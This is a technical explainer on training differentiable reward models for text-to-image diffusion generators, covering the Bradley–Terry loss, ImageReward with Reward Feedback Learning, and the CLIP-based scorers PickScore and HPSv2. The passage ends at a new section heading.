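# Training differentiable image scorers from human and vision-language judgments

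## Why gradient methods need a learned scorer

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Pretraining teaches it to imitate captioned images from the web, which are often not the pictures people would choose. Developers therefore train the generator further against a *scorer*, or reward model, which is a second neural network that takes an image and its prompt and returns one number, higher for better images. The scorer is differentiable, meaning that its output has a derivative with respect to every pixel. These derivatives show which small changes to the image would raise the score. One family of training methods backpropagates them through the generator to adjust its weights.

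The score is based on judgments from people who compare images, or from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Neither source supplies a derivative, so developers train the scorer to imitate their judgments. The judgment that a scorer imitates is its *target*.

### How a score reaches the generator

Most of these generators are diffusion models. In a diffusion model, a network called the denoiser is trained to remove random noise that has been added to real images (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, with the prompt as an extra input at each step, until the image is clean.

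Denoising pixels directly takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the denoising into a compressed representation called the *latent*. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. The model does all the denoising on that grid, and a decoder network then turns the result into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion works this way.

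Write $x_T$ for the starting noise, $x_{t-1} = g_\theta(x_t, c)$ for one denoising step with weights $\theta$ and prompt $c$, $y = D(x_0)$ for the decoded image and $r(y, c)$ for its score. The same weights act at every step, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_0}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial g_\theta(x_t,c)}{\partial \theta}.$$

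The leftmost factor is the scorer's derivative with respect to the pixels. The next is the decoder's derivative with respect to the latent, and the sum adds the contributions of the denoising steps. Inside the sum, $\partial x_0/\partial x_{t-1}$ is a product of the derivatives of all later steps. Because the scorer's derivative multiplies every term, a scorer whose derivative is zero or undefined gives no usable gradient for training. The derivative of the score, passed back in this way, is called the *reward gradient*.

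*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) computed this whole expression for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps, by backpropagating through 50 applications of the denoiser. This takes a lot of memory and time, and the gradients can be unstable, so later methods shorten the backward pass or approximate it. A recent example, *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio et al., 2026), takes the scorer's gradient at the finished image, adds fresh noise to that image, and trains the generator to shift its prediction at the noisy state by the same gradient. In effect, this replaces the derivative of the remaining sampling steps with the identity. The method still needs the scorer's own derivative, which it takes from PickScore and HPSv2.1, two scorers from 2023.

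### Training and selection without the derivative

A score is also useful without its gradient. In *best-of-n selection*, the generator makes n images from different starting noises and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator's weights unchanged, and the scorer need not be differentiable. However, *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) points out that the computation needed for each request grows with n.

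*Policy-gradient training* does change the weights. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a random action and estimate the direction of improvement as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

The update makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable, in proportion to the score. It differentiates the generator's step probabilities rather than $r$, so $r$ can be a black box. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file as one reward, and the similarity between the prompt and a VLM's short description of the image as another.

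A differentiable scorer provides a gradient for each image, which holds far more information than a single score. On a score for aesthetic quality, Clark and colleagues' gradient method learned more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient algorithms of Black and colleagues. That ratio comes from one task in 2023, and policy-gradient methods have since become more efficient. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between the two approaches. Practical gradient estimates have little random error but are strongly biased at the noisiest steps, while estimates from score values alone are unbiased but have large random error towards the end of sampling.

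Even policy-gradient training needs a scorer that can handle many queries. The policy-gradient run that Clark and colleagues used for comparison took 50,000 score queries to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4, far too many for human raters to answer.

Avoiding the gradient does not avoid the scorer's mistakes either. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) selected images by the confidence of a pretrained classifier and found that the variety of the images collapsed as the number of candidates grew, which they call "verifier hacking". In *Flash-BoN* (2026), selecting images with the scorer ImageReward raised the average score of the chosen image from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, and the rest of a 300-second search added almost nothing. The paper attributes this to the scorer giving nearly identical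 values to a narrow band of images.

### Why a choice or a verdict has no slope

Suppose an annotator compares images A and B and clicks on A. If one pixel of A were slightly brighter, the annotator would still click on A. The choice, as a function of the pixels, is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few boundaries, so its derivative is zero or undefined. A rating from 1 to 10 has more jumps but is still flat between them. Trying to measure a slope by changing each pixel value in turn and asking again would take 786,432 more judgments for a 512 × 512 color image.

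A VLM's verdict breaks the gradient later, when the model samples a word. Everything the model computes up to the probabilities of the possible next words varies smoothly with the image. The model then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which gives a category such as "yes", "no" or a grade of 7. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that word unchanged. If the VLM writes out its reasoning before the verdict, each sampled word feeds into the next, so the gradient path breaks at every word. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that written verdicts are also coarse, typically binary or on a short scale. A developer who wants a gradient has to use the probabilities before the draw or train a separate network that maps the image straight to a number.

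### Two scorers that predate preference training

Two such networks predate the large sets of image comparisons collected for this purpose. CLIP, published by OpenAI in 2021, turns images and texts into vectors. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, pulling the vectors of matching pairs together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) scores captions by this similarity, using the formula $2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}), 0)$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the text vector and $\mathbf{v}$ the image vector. The factor 2.5 only stretches the scale, since the cosines they observed ran from about zero to 0.4. The same score can also rate how well an image fits its prompt.

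The LAION aesthetic predictor is even simpler. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model that takes CLIP's image vector as input and was fitted to people's 1-to-10 ratings of AI-generated images, logos and photographs. Other architectures had slightly lower prediction error, but Schuhmann's team kept the linear model because they preferred its rankings when they looked at the images. It was first used as a filter, and the developers of Stable Diffusion V1 trained on the images it scored 5 or higher.

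CLIP similarity and the aesthetic predictor are both differentiable, but neither is well suited to choosing between two images for the same prompt. CLIP's training data contain no judgments of quality, and the aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as an input. On the human comparisons that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected for *ImageReward*, CLIP similarity picked the preferred image 54.8% of the time and the aesthetic predictor 57.4%, where chance would give 50%.

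### The Bradley–Terry loss

To do better, developers fit the scorer directly to the comparisons. Each comparison is a *preference pair*, which consists of two images for one prompt and a label for the preferred one. A pair contains no score, so developers must assume some relation between scores and choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

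Give each image $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and assume that people prefer $i$ to $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. Now let the scorer output the logarithm, $r_i = \log \gamma_i$, so that it can take any value. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of probabilities over all pairs into a sum, and each pair contributes the loss

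$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the preferred image scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the observed choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. Had the annotator chosen the other image, the loss would be −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17, and training would move the two scores closer together and, if similar labels continued, reverse their order. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) explains that ordinary gradient descent can minimize this loss directly because computing it from the images involves no random sampling.

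The formula uses only the difference between the two images' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Because both images in a pair share a prompt, a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without affecting the fit to the data. A score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.9 on another is therefore no evidence that people like the first image more. This particular problem doesn't affect the reward gradient, because the derivative of a constant with respect to the image is zero.

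The Bradley–Terry model also forces all images for a prompt into one ranking. Ten images form 45 pairs, each with its own probability of preference, but the model has only nine free parameters to describe all 45. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can fit circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### From what people want to the trained generator

Several substitutions now stand between people's wishes and the finished generator:

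what people want → the labels collected → the scorer's values → the scorer's gradient → the trained generator

The labels depend on who votes and which images and prompts they see. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a current Bradley–Terry scorer fitted to about 5 million pairs of votes from the public Arena leaderboard. The votes cover images from more than 100 generators, after filtering for careless voters and poor prompts. The scorer measures overall appeal but doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, so its developers add separate rewards for that.

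Converting labels into scores also loses information. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) objects that developers train scorers on pairs but apply them to single images, and that one number combines many different reasons for liking an image. A generator can then raise its score through brightness, contrast or saturation while neglecting the prompt. This is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the quality it should measure stagnates or falls. Even where a scorer's values are correct, its gradient can be wrong, and following that gradient for hundreds or thousands of updates may lead the generator to produce images unlike any that annotators labeled.

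### Preference accuracy and its ceiling

Most published evaluations test one of these substitutions, the step from labels to values. *Preference accuracy* is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the scorer scores the preferred image higher. The best attainable accuracy is below 100% because people disagree and each test label records one person's opinion.

Let $q$ be the probability that a label matches the majority view and $a$ the share of pairs on which the scorer picks the majority's choice. Scorer and label agree when both match the majority or both miss it. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

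$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.75$, a scorer that always finds the majority choice has a measured accuracy of only 75%. A measured accuracy of 65% gives $0.65 = 0.25 + 0.5a$, so the scorer finds the majority choice 80% of the time ($a = 0.80$).

The 75% figure is close to what Xu and colleagues' data imply. Two annotators who each match the majority with probability $q$ agree with each other with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 62.5% at $q = 0.75$. Xu and colleagues measured 65.3% agreement, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.78. Agreement was higher in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), where three annotators compared 400 image pairs and two annotators agreed 83.8% of the time when both chose an image. That corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.91, though leaving out the ties probably removes many of the hardest pairs. At 0.91,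 the same measured 65% would mean that the scorer finds the majority choice only 68% of the time.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, so a correction for noise is only a rough guide. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels are noisiest when two images are close in quality, and a scorer is likely to err on the same pairs. Suppose that 95% of labels match the majority on half the pairs, the easy ones, and 55% do on the hard half, which still averages 75%. A scorer that guesses on the hard pairs and picks the majority choice on 83% of the easy ones again agrees with 65% of labels, but it picks the majority choice on only 67% of all pairs.

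Some of the disagreement may not be noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements about language-model answers to causes such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in style. If the same holds for images, the "majority view" already simplifies what people want.

Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test, so accuracies from different test sets are hardly comparable. Hessel and colleagues found that on pairs of human captions, CLIPScore agreed with the majority 99.3% of the time when one caption was wrong and 56.5% of the time when both were correct.

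Even on a fixed test set, accuracy does not measure how far apart two scores are, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 count the same as scores of 0.41 and 0.40. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that policy-gradient training of a language model can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model tends to produce. They also warn that accuracy can mislead when those outputs differ from the ones in the benchmark. This problem grows as an image generator trains, because each update moves its images further from those the annotators compared.

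Accuracy on preference pairs doesn't measure a scorer's gradient. It compares the scorer's values at two separate images, while the gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in one image. Two scorers can rank every test pair identically and still have opposite gradients at the image the generator has just produced. Preference datasets contain few pairs that differ by only a slight change in pixel values, so the labels constrain the gradient only indirectly.

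## ImageReward and training a generator on its gradients

Xu and colleagues introduced ImageReward, which they describe as the first general-purpose scorer of human preference for text-to-image generation. They measured how well its scores agreed with people's rankings, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on its gradient and asked people to compare the new images with the original model's.

### From user prompts to ranked images

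The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people gave Stable Diffusion, along with the resulting images. To cover a wide range of subjects, Xu and colleagues turned each prompt into a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbors and used the number of neighbors not yet selected to decide which prompt to take next. They selected 10,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 images.

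A professional annotation company supplied the annotators. Applicants studied a written guide and took a test, and the researchers rejected those whose answers differed too much from the researchers' answers or from other annotators'. For each image, the annotators gave ratings from 1 to 7 for alignment (how well it matches the prompt), fidelity (whether objects have the right shape and no obvious errors) and overall quality. They also ticked boxes for problems such as distorted bodies or violent content. They then ranked the images for each prompt by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings.

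Each prompt had one annotator, and an inspector checked the work. After two months, Xu and colleagues had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 preference pairs. The public release, *ImageRewardDB* on Hugging Face, lists about 156,000 pairs for the same number of prompts, probably because it includes ties.

When the criteria conflicted, the guide usually ranked fidelity and harmlessness above alignment, so a well-drawn picture that missed part of the prompt could rank above a clumsy one that included everything. An image counted as harmless if it had no sexual, violent, demeaning or disturbing content. The annotators saw the English prompts with machine translations into Chinese, and the guide advised them to look up unfamiliar artists online. The scorer therefore learns from rankings that trained annotators made using this guide, which may differ from those the people who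 wrote the prompts would have made.

The labels also reflect the faults of the generators of the time. Distorted bodies were the most common problem, with an average frequency of 21% across prompt categories. Unwanted repetition of objects or body parts was next, at 3%.

### How the network reads an image and its prompt

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. It uses a BLIP text encoder with *cross-attention*, in which the representation of each word draws on features from different parts of the image, whereas CLIP compares finished image and text vectors. In a copy of the scorer's code on Hugging Face, the vector at the first text position goes into a small output network that returns one number. The code then subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation to get the score.

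The resulting scores have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. For a prompt asking for a painting of an ocean with clouds and birds, Xu and colleagues list four example images with scores of 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03.

The code cuts the prompt off after 35 tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). One prompt in the dataset begins with "painting of a holy woman", followed by a long list of style terms and then the names of three artists. By a rough count, the artists' names fall after the cut, so neither the score nor its gradient depends on them.

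Xu and colleagues trained the network with the Bradley–Terry loss on every pair in each ranking. It quickly overfitted, and they got the best validation accuracy by freezing 70% of the transformer layers.

ImageReward's accuracy rose only from 63.1% with 1,000 training prompts to 65.1% with 8,000. A version built on CLIP reached 63.0% with all 8,000, so changing the backbone raised accuracy about as much as collecting eight times as many labels.

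### Accuracy and agreement

The 65.1% was measured on 6,399 pairs from 466 held-out prompts. On the same pairs, CLIP similarity reached 54.8% and BLIP's image–text similarity, without preference training, 57.8%. For comparison, on a separate set of 778 pairs from 40 prompts, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time and two researchers 71.2%.

ImageReward also agreed with individual annotators on 65.3% of those 778 pairs, so it predicted one annotator's choice about as well as another annotator did. If its errors were independent of theirs, it would pick the majority choice about 78% of the time, as a single annotator would, and a better scorer could do considerably better.

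A scorer could still exceed the 65.3% agreement figure on the main test. Xu and colleagues took the 466 test prompts from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers, so these labels are probably cleaner than the training labels. The test therefore measures how closely a scorer matches the researchers' reading of the guide, and accuracy on the average annotator's labels could be lower. PickScore and HPS, two scorers trained on other people's choices, reached 62.8% and 60.8% on this test set, but only ImageReward had been trained on labels made under the same rules.

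ImageReward identified the worst image in a set more often than the best. When annotators picked their favorite and least favorite from sets of eight images, ImageReward gave its highest score to the favorite 39.6% of the time and its lowest score to the least favorite 49.1% of the time. Random guessing would match each pick 12.5% of the time.

Even a moderately accurate scorer is useful when there are many candidates. Xu and colleagues took prompts with 9, 25 or 64 images, selected the top three by each scorer, and asked three annotators to rank the selections. ImageReward's selections beat random ones 77.1% of the time, CLIP's 69.3%, the LAION aesthetic predictor's 69.8% and BLIP's 65.8%. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that ImageReward outperforms CLIP by 38.6%. That figure matches the gap between winning 69.3% and losing 30.7% of these comparisons. ImageReward's preference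 accuracy is only about 10 percentage points higher than CLIP's.

### One update of Reward Feedback Learning

Choosing the best of 64 images means generating all 64. To get better images from a single attempt, Xu and colleagues developed Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which trains the generator on the scorer's gradient. Their sampler takes 40 denoising steps. With steps counted from the initial noise, so that step 40 completes the image, one reward update works as follows:

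1. Take a prompt, draw random noise and pick a number $s$ between 30 and 39.
2. Run $s$ denoising steps without storing the intermediate values needed for backpropagation.
3. Run the denoiser once more, now storing those values, and use its output to predict the finished latent in one jump.
4. Decode the predicted latent into an image and score it with ImageReward.
5. Backpropagate the score through the scorer, the decoder and that one run of the denoiser, then adjust only the denoiser's weights.

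The jump in step 3 is possible because the noisy latent $z_s$ is a weighted sum of a clean latent and noise, with known weights $\alpha_s$ and $\sigma_s$. The denoiser estimates the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_s,c)$. Subtracting the estimate and rescaling gives the predicted clean latent

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{z_s - \sigma_s\,\epsilon_\theta(z_s,c)}{\alpha_s}.$$

Because ReFL treats $z_s$ as a constant, the reward gradient has just one term:

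$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} \approx -\frac{\sigma_s}{\alpha_s}\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(z_s,c)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $y$ is the decoded image. The full gradient would sum over all 40 steps. ReFL leaves out the effect of the weights on the earlier steps that produced $z_s$, which saves most of the memory. The update can still change the composition of the image, because the generator uses the same weights at every step.

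In a copy of the training script on Hugging Face, the scorer's loss is $0.001 \times \max(0,\, 2 - r)$, where $r$ is the image's score. Images that score 2 or higher, at least about two standard deviations above the mean, contribute no gradient. Below 2, the loss has the same slope at every score. The script also shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels before scoring it. A 512 × 512 image loses about four-fifths of its pixels, so the scorer has little information about very fine detail.

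To keep the generator from overfitting to the scorer, Xu and colleagues alternate these updates with ordinary pretraining. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real captioned image and minimize the squared error of the denoiser's estimate,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z,c)\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the noised latent. The real images came from a set of 625,000 with high aesthetic scores, and each round used 64 of them alongside 64 prompts for ReFL. The script on Hugging Face, which names Jiazheng Xu as its author, contains only the reward loss. Anyone who runs it unchanged trains without this safeguard.

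ReFL also needs more memory and computation because it backpropagates through the decoder, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out. ReFL remains a reference point for newer methods. For example, *FewStepRL* (2026) shows that one setting of the recent method DiffusionOPSD approximates ReFL.

### Why the gradient comes from late steps

ReFL needs the score of a predicted image to be informative about the finished one. To check this, Xu and colleagues took several starting noises, predicted the clean image at each denoising step, and scored the predictions. For the first 15 steps, every prediction scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better images began to score higher than the rest, and after about 30 the scores generally separated good results from bad ones.

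When a lot of noise remains, a one-step prediction is blurry, and ImageReward's training data contained only finished images. Its gradient at that point would be a direction for improving the blurry prediction, which may not improve the final image.

Xu and colleagues tried using only step 40, where the prediction is the final image, and report that training was very unstable and the results were bad. They do not explain why. One possible reason is that very little noise remains before the last step, so $\sigma_s/\alpha_s$ in the gradient formula is small and the denoiser can change only fine detail. Picking the step at random includes some steps where it can still change larger features.

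Training through the last step alone does not always cause instability, however. Clark and colleagues did this and got slightly higher scores than with ReFL. They added small matrices to the network and trained only those (a technique called LoRA), while Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself. This may explain the different results, but the two experiments also used different scorers and settings.

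### How people judged the trained generator

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with three methods that use the scorer's values to choose or weight training images. They applied all of them to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ImageReward as the scorer:

- *RAFT* generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, fine-tunes the generator on the 10,000 highest-scoring images, and can then repeat the process with the new generator.
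- *Reward weighting* keeps all the generated images but multiplies each one's training loss by its score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- *Dataset filtering* fine-tunes on high-scoring images together with low-scoring ones whose prompts begin with "Weird image." This teaches the generator to associate poor images with that phrase.

Annotators ranked the outputs for 466 real user prompts and 90 prompts designed to be difficult. The table gives each method's win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

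| Method | Real user prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, first round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, second round | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, third round | 21.0% | 26.2% |

RAFT got worse with each round of training on its own selected images. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to the limited quality of the images the generator could produce. They attribute the poor result for reward weighting to bad images, which still get a positive weight, so the generator still learns to imitate them.

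ReFL ranked first, but it beat dataset filtering, the simplest alternative, in only 52% of direct comparisons. The annotators ranked the images using the same guide used to label ImageReward's training data, so a win means a better image by that guide's standards.

These 2023 results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which newer generators have long since replaced. It was behind even then, placing fourth in Xu and colleagues' ranking of six generators, after Openjourney, Stable Diffusion 2.1-base and DALL-E 2. A 58.8% win rate against it is weak evidence of how much ReFL would improve a current model.

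### How much of the score people could see

With a win rate of 58.8%, people still preferred the original model's image in about two of every five comparisons. A separate evaluation in the same paper helps explain the modest gain. The original model's images had a mean ImageReward score of 0.11. Keeping the best of 64 images raised the mean to 1.34 and won 73.3% of comparisons with the original model. ReFL raised the mean to only 0.61 and won 58.4%.

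Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning should grow in proportion to the difference in score. Best-of-64 selection gained 0.82 in log-odds per point of score, and ReFL gained 0.67. On the difficult prompts, selection gained 0.87 and ReFL gained 1.18. This rough calculation doesn't consistently show that people valued a point gained by training less than one gained by selection. ReFL's win rate was modest mainly because it raised the score so little in this short run.

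The same evaluation compared HPS, PickScore and ImageReward. Selecting images with them gave win rates of 67.2%, 72.2% and 73.3%, respectively, and training on their gradients gave 52.9%, 56.9% and 58.4%. The scorers ranked in the same order for both uses, but three scorers and such small gaps are weak evidence that better selectors generally provide better gradients.

*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a longer run. The team reimplemented ReFL at Pinterest and trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts until the score stopped rising. The mean ImageReward score rose from 0.17 to 1.29, the highest of the five methods compared, but ReFL came fourth in human preference. Its images had become over-detailed, with high-frequency noise, which Zhang and colleagues identify as reward hacking.

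Reward weighting, which had lost to the untrained model in the 2023 experiment, came second with a score of only 0.44. Zhang and colleagues had given it far more prompts, which may explain the better result. RAFT diverged again and came last. Raters compared each method with the team's own policy-gradient model, which came first, so the ranking does not show whether ReFL's images were better or worse than those of the original Stable Diffusion 2.

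The score of 1.29 is close to the 1.34 that best-of-64 selection reached on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where people clearly preferred the selected images. The two scores are only loosely comparable because the base models and prompts differ. The images may be so different despite the similar scores because selection can only pick images that the original generator already produces, and those resemble the ones the annotators ranked. Gradient training can move the generator to images it would almost never have produced, where no labels constrain the scorer.

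The same problem appeared when *DiffusionReward* (2025) applied ReFL to restoring damaged photographs of faces. Some runs produced heavily stylized faces, and others repeated the same blemishes across faces. Pretraining on real images offers some protection. When Zhang and colleagues removed the pretraining loss from their policy-gradient method, its images became grainier and less realistic after the same number of updates.

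## PickScore and HPSv2, scorers built on CLIP

ImageReward processes a prompt and an image together. PickScore and HPSv2, two other widely used scorers from 2023, keep the design of CLIP, in which separate networks encode the text and the image, and the results are combined only in the last step. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*, and Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained HPSv2 in *Human Preference Score v2*. Both teams fine-tuned the same version of CLIP with almost the same settings. The two scorers differ mainly in whose choices they were trained on.

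### Two encoders and one inner product

CLIP's text encoder turns a prompt $x$ into a vector $E_{\text{txt}}(x)$, and its image encoder turns an image $y$ into a vector $E_{\text{img}}(y)$ of the same length. Both scorers take the inner product of the two vectors and multiply it by a learned constant $T$:

$$s(x,y) = T\;E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y).$$

In the version of CLIP that both teams used, each vector has 1,024 entries. The image encoder cuts a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches. The text encoder accepts up to 77 tokens, more than twice ImageReward's limit.

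This design makes scoring cheap. Picking the best of 100 images for a prompt takes 100 runs of the image encoder but only one of the text encoder. A network with cross-attention, like ImageReward, has to process the text again for every image. Training on the gradient is also simple, because the text vector is a constant:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial y} = T\,\Big(\frac{\partial E_{\text{img}}}{\partial y}\Big)^{\!\top} E_{\text{txt}}(x).$$

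The prompt affects the reward gradient only through the 1,024 numbers in its vector.

The drawback is that the image encoder has no access to the prompt, so it must fit everything a prompt might mention into one vector. To distinguish a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere, that vector must encode which color belongs to which object and which object is on top, and the text vector must encode the same facts in a matching form. This is possible in principle because the text encoder processes words in order, but CLIP's pretraining does little to encourage it. The wrong captions in a training batch rarely contain the same words in a different order, so recognizing the objects is usually enough to find the right caption. Tests of counting and spatial relations, discussed with HPSv3 in the next section, probe this weakness.

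The inner product can also reward images for qualities that have nothing to do with the prompt. Let $m$ be the average text vector over all prompts and $d(x)$ the difference between a particular prompt's vector and that average. Then

$$s(x,y) = T\,m\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y) + T\,d(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y).$$

The first term depends only on the image, much like the LAION aesthetic predictor's score. The second term measures how well the image fits the particular prompt. Training on preferences can change either term.

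### Choices made in the Pick-a-Pic app

Kirstain and colleagues wanted judgments from people who had written the prompts. They built a web app that generated two images for a user's prompt and asked the user to choose one or declare a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, the team tried showing four images and leaving out the tie option, but two images with a tie option gave the best engagement and the best agreement between raters.

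The team recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team first limited each user to 1,000 choices and later raised the limit. It banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe content, ran several copies of the app at once or chose implausibly fast. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL.

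The version of the dataset used to train PickScore has 583,747 training examples, from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. A later version has more than a million. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples come from the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times.

### Training PickScore

For a clear choice of $y_1$, PickScore uses the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d = s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)$. Kirstain and colleagues treat a tie as a 50/50 preference, which gives

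$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d) - \log 2.$$

The loss for a tie is zero when the two scores are equal and grows as they move apart, reaching about 0.08 at a difference of 0.8. Training on ties therefore pushes the scorer to give similar scores to images that users find equally good.

The team weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears, so that a few popular prompts would not dominate. A prompt with 60 comparisons therefore has about the same total influence as one with 3. Users who wrote many prompts still have more influence than those who wrote one.

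Training used 512,000 examples (4,000 steps of 128 each), less than one pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight A100 GPUs. The team also tried a loss closer to CLIP's original, which compares each preferred image with all the other images in the batch as well. They expected it to preserve more of CLIP's general abilities, but it reached only 65.2% accuracy, against 70.5% for PickScore.

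### What "superhuman" accuracy means

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman" because it reached 70.5% accuracy on held-out choices, compared with 68.0% for human experts. Both figures use a measure of accuracy that accounts for ties. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. A scorer predicts a tie when its probabilities for the two images differ by less than a threshold, which the team tuned separately for each scorer on the validation set.

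Chance on this measure is 56.8%. Always choosing one of the images would earn 50% on average, but always answering "tie" earns half a point for every clear choice and a full point for every tie. If that strategy explains the baseline, 13.6% of the test labels are ties, and a scorer that never predicted a tie would need to get 73.7% of the clear choices right to reach 70.5%. The adjusted figures are not comparable with the ordinary preference accuracies reported for ImageReward.

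| Predictor | Adjusted accuracy on Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---:|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| CLIP, before fine-tuning | 60.8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8% |
| Chance | 56.8% |

The "experts" were friends and colleagues of the researchers. They saw the prompt and the two images but didn't know what the user had in mind. A user who types "female portrait photo", for example, may want a particular mood or style that the prompt leaves out. "Superhuman" therefore means that PickScore predicts a user's choice better than another person who sees only the prompt and the images. It doesn't mean that PickScore judges images better than people do.

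PickScore's margin over the experts is also small. The test set has 500 examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, nearly as large as the margin. PickScore may have had an advantage, because the team kept the test prompts out of the training data but did not exclude other data from the users who wrote them.

PickScore did better at ranking whole generators. Kirstain and colleagues used about 14,000 user choices between images to rate 45 combinations of model and settings, much as chess players are rated. PickScore's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.67 for HPS, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. Averaging over many comparisons cancels much of the error in individual ones.

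Kirstain and colleagues informally observed that when PickScore and the original CLIP disagreed, PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard*, a 2026 benchmark paper, likewise describes ImageReward as putting more emphasis on the prompt than PickScore does. PickScore does not ignore prompts, however. When Kirstain and colleagues selected one image out of 100, PickScore's choice had a higher CLIP similarity to the prompt than the aesthetic predictor's choice in 90.5% of cases.

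### From Discord choices to hired annotators

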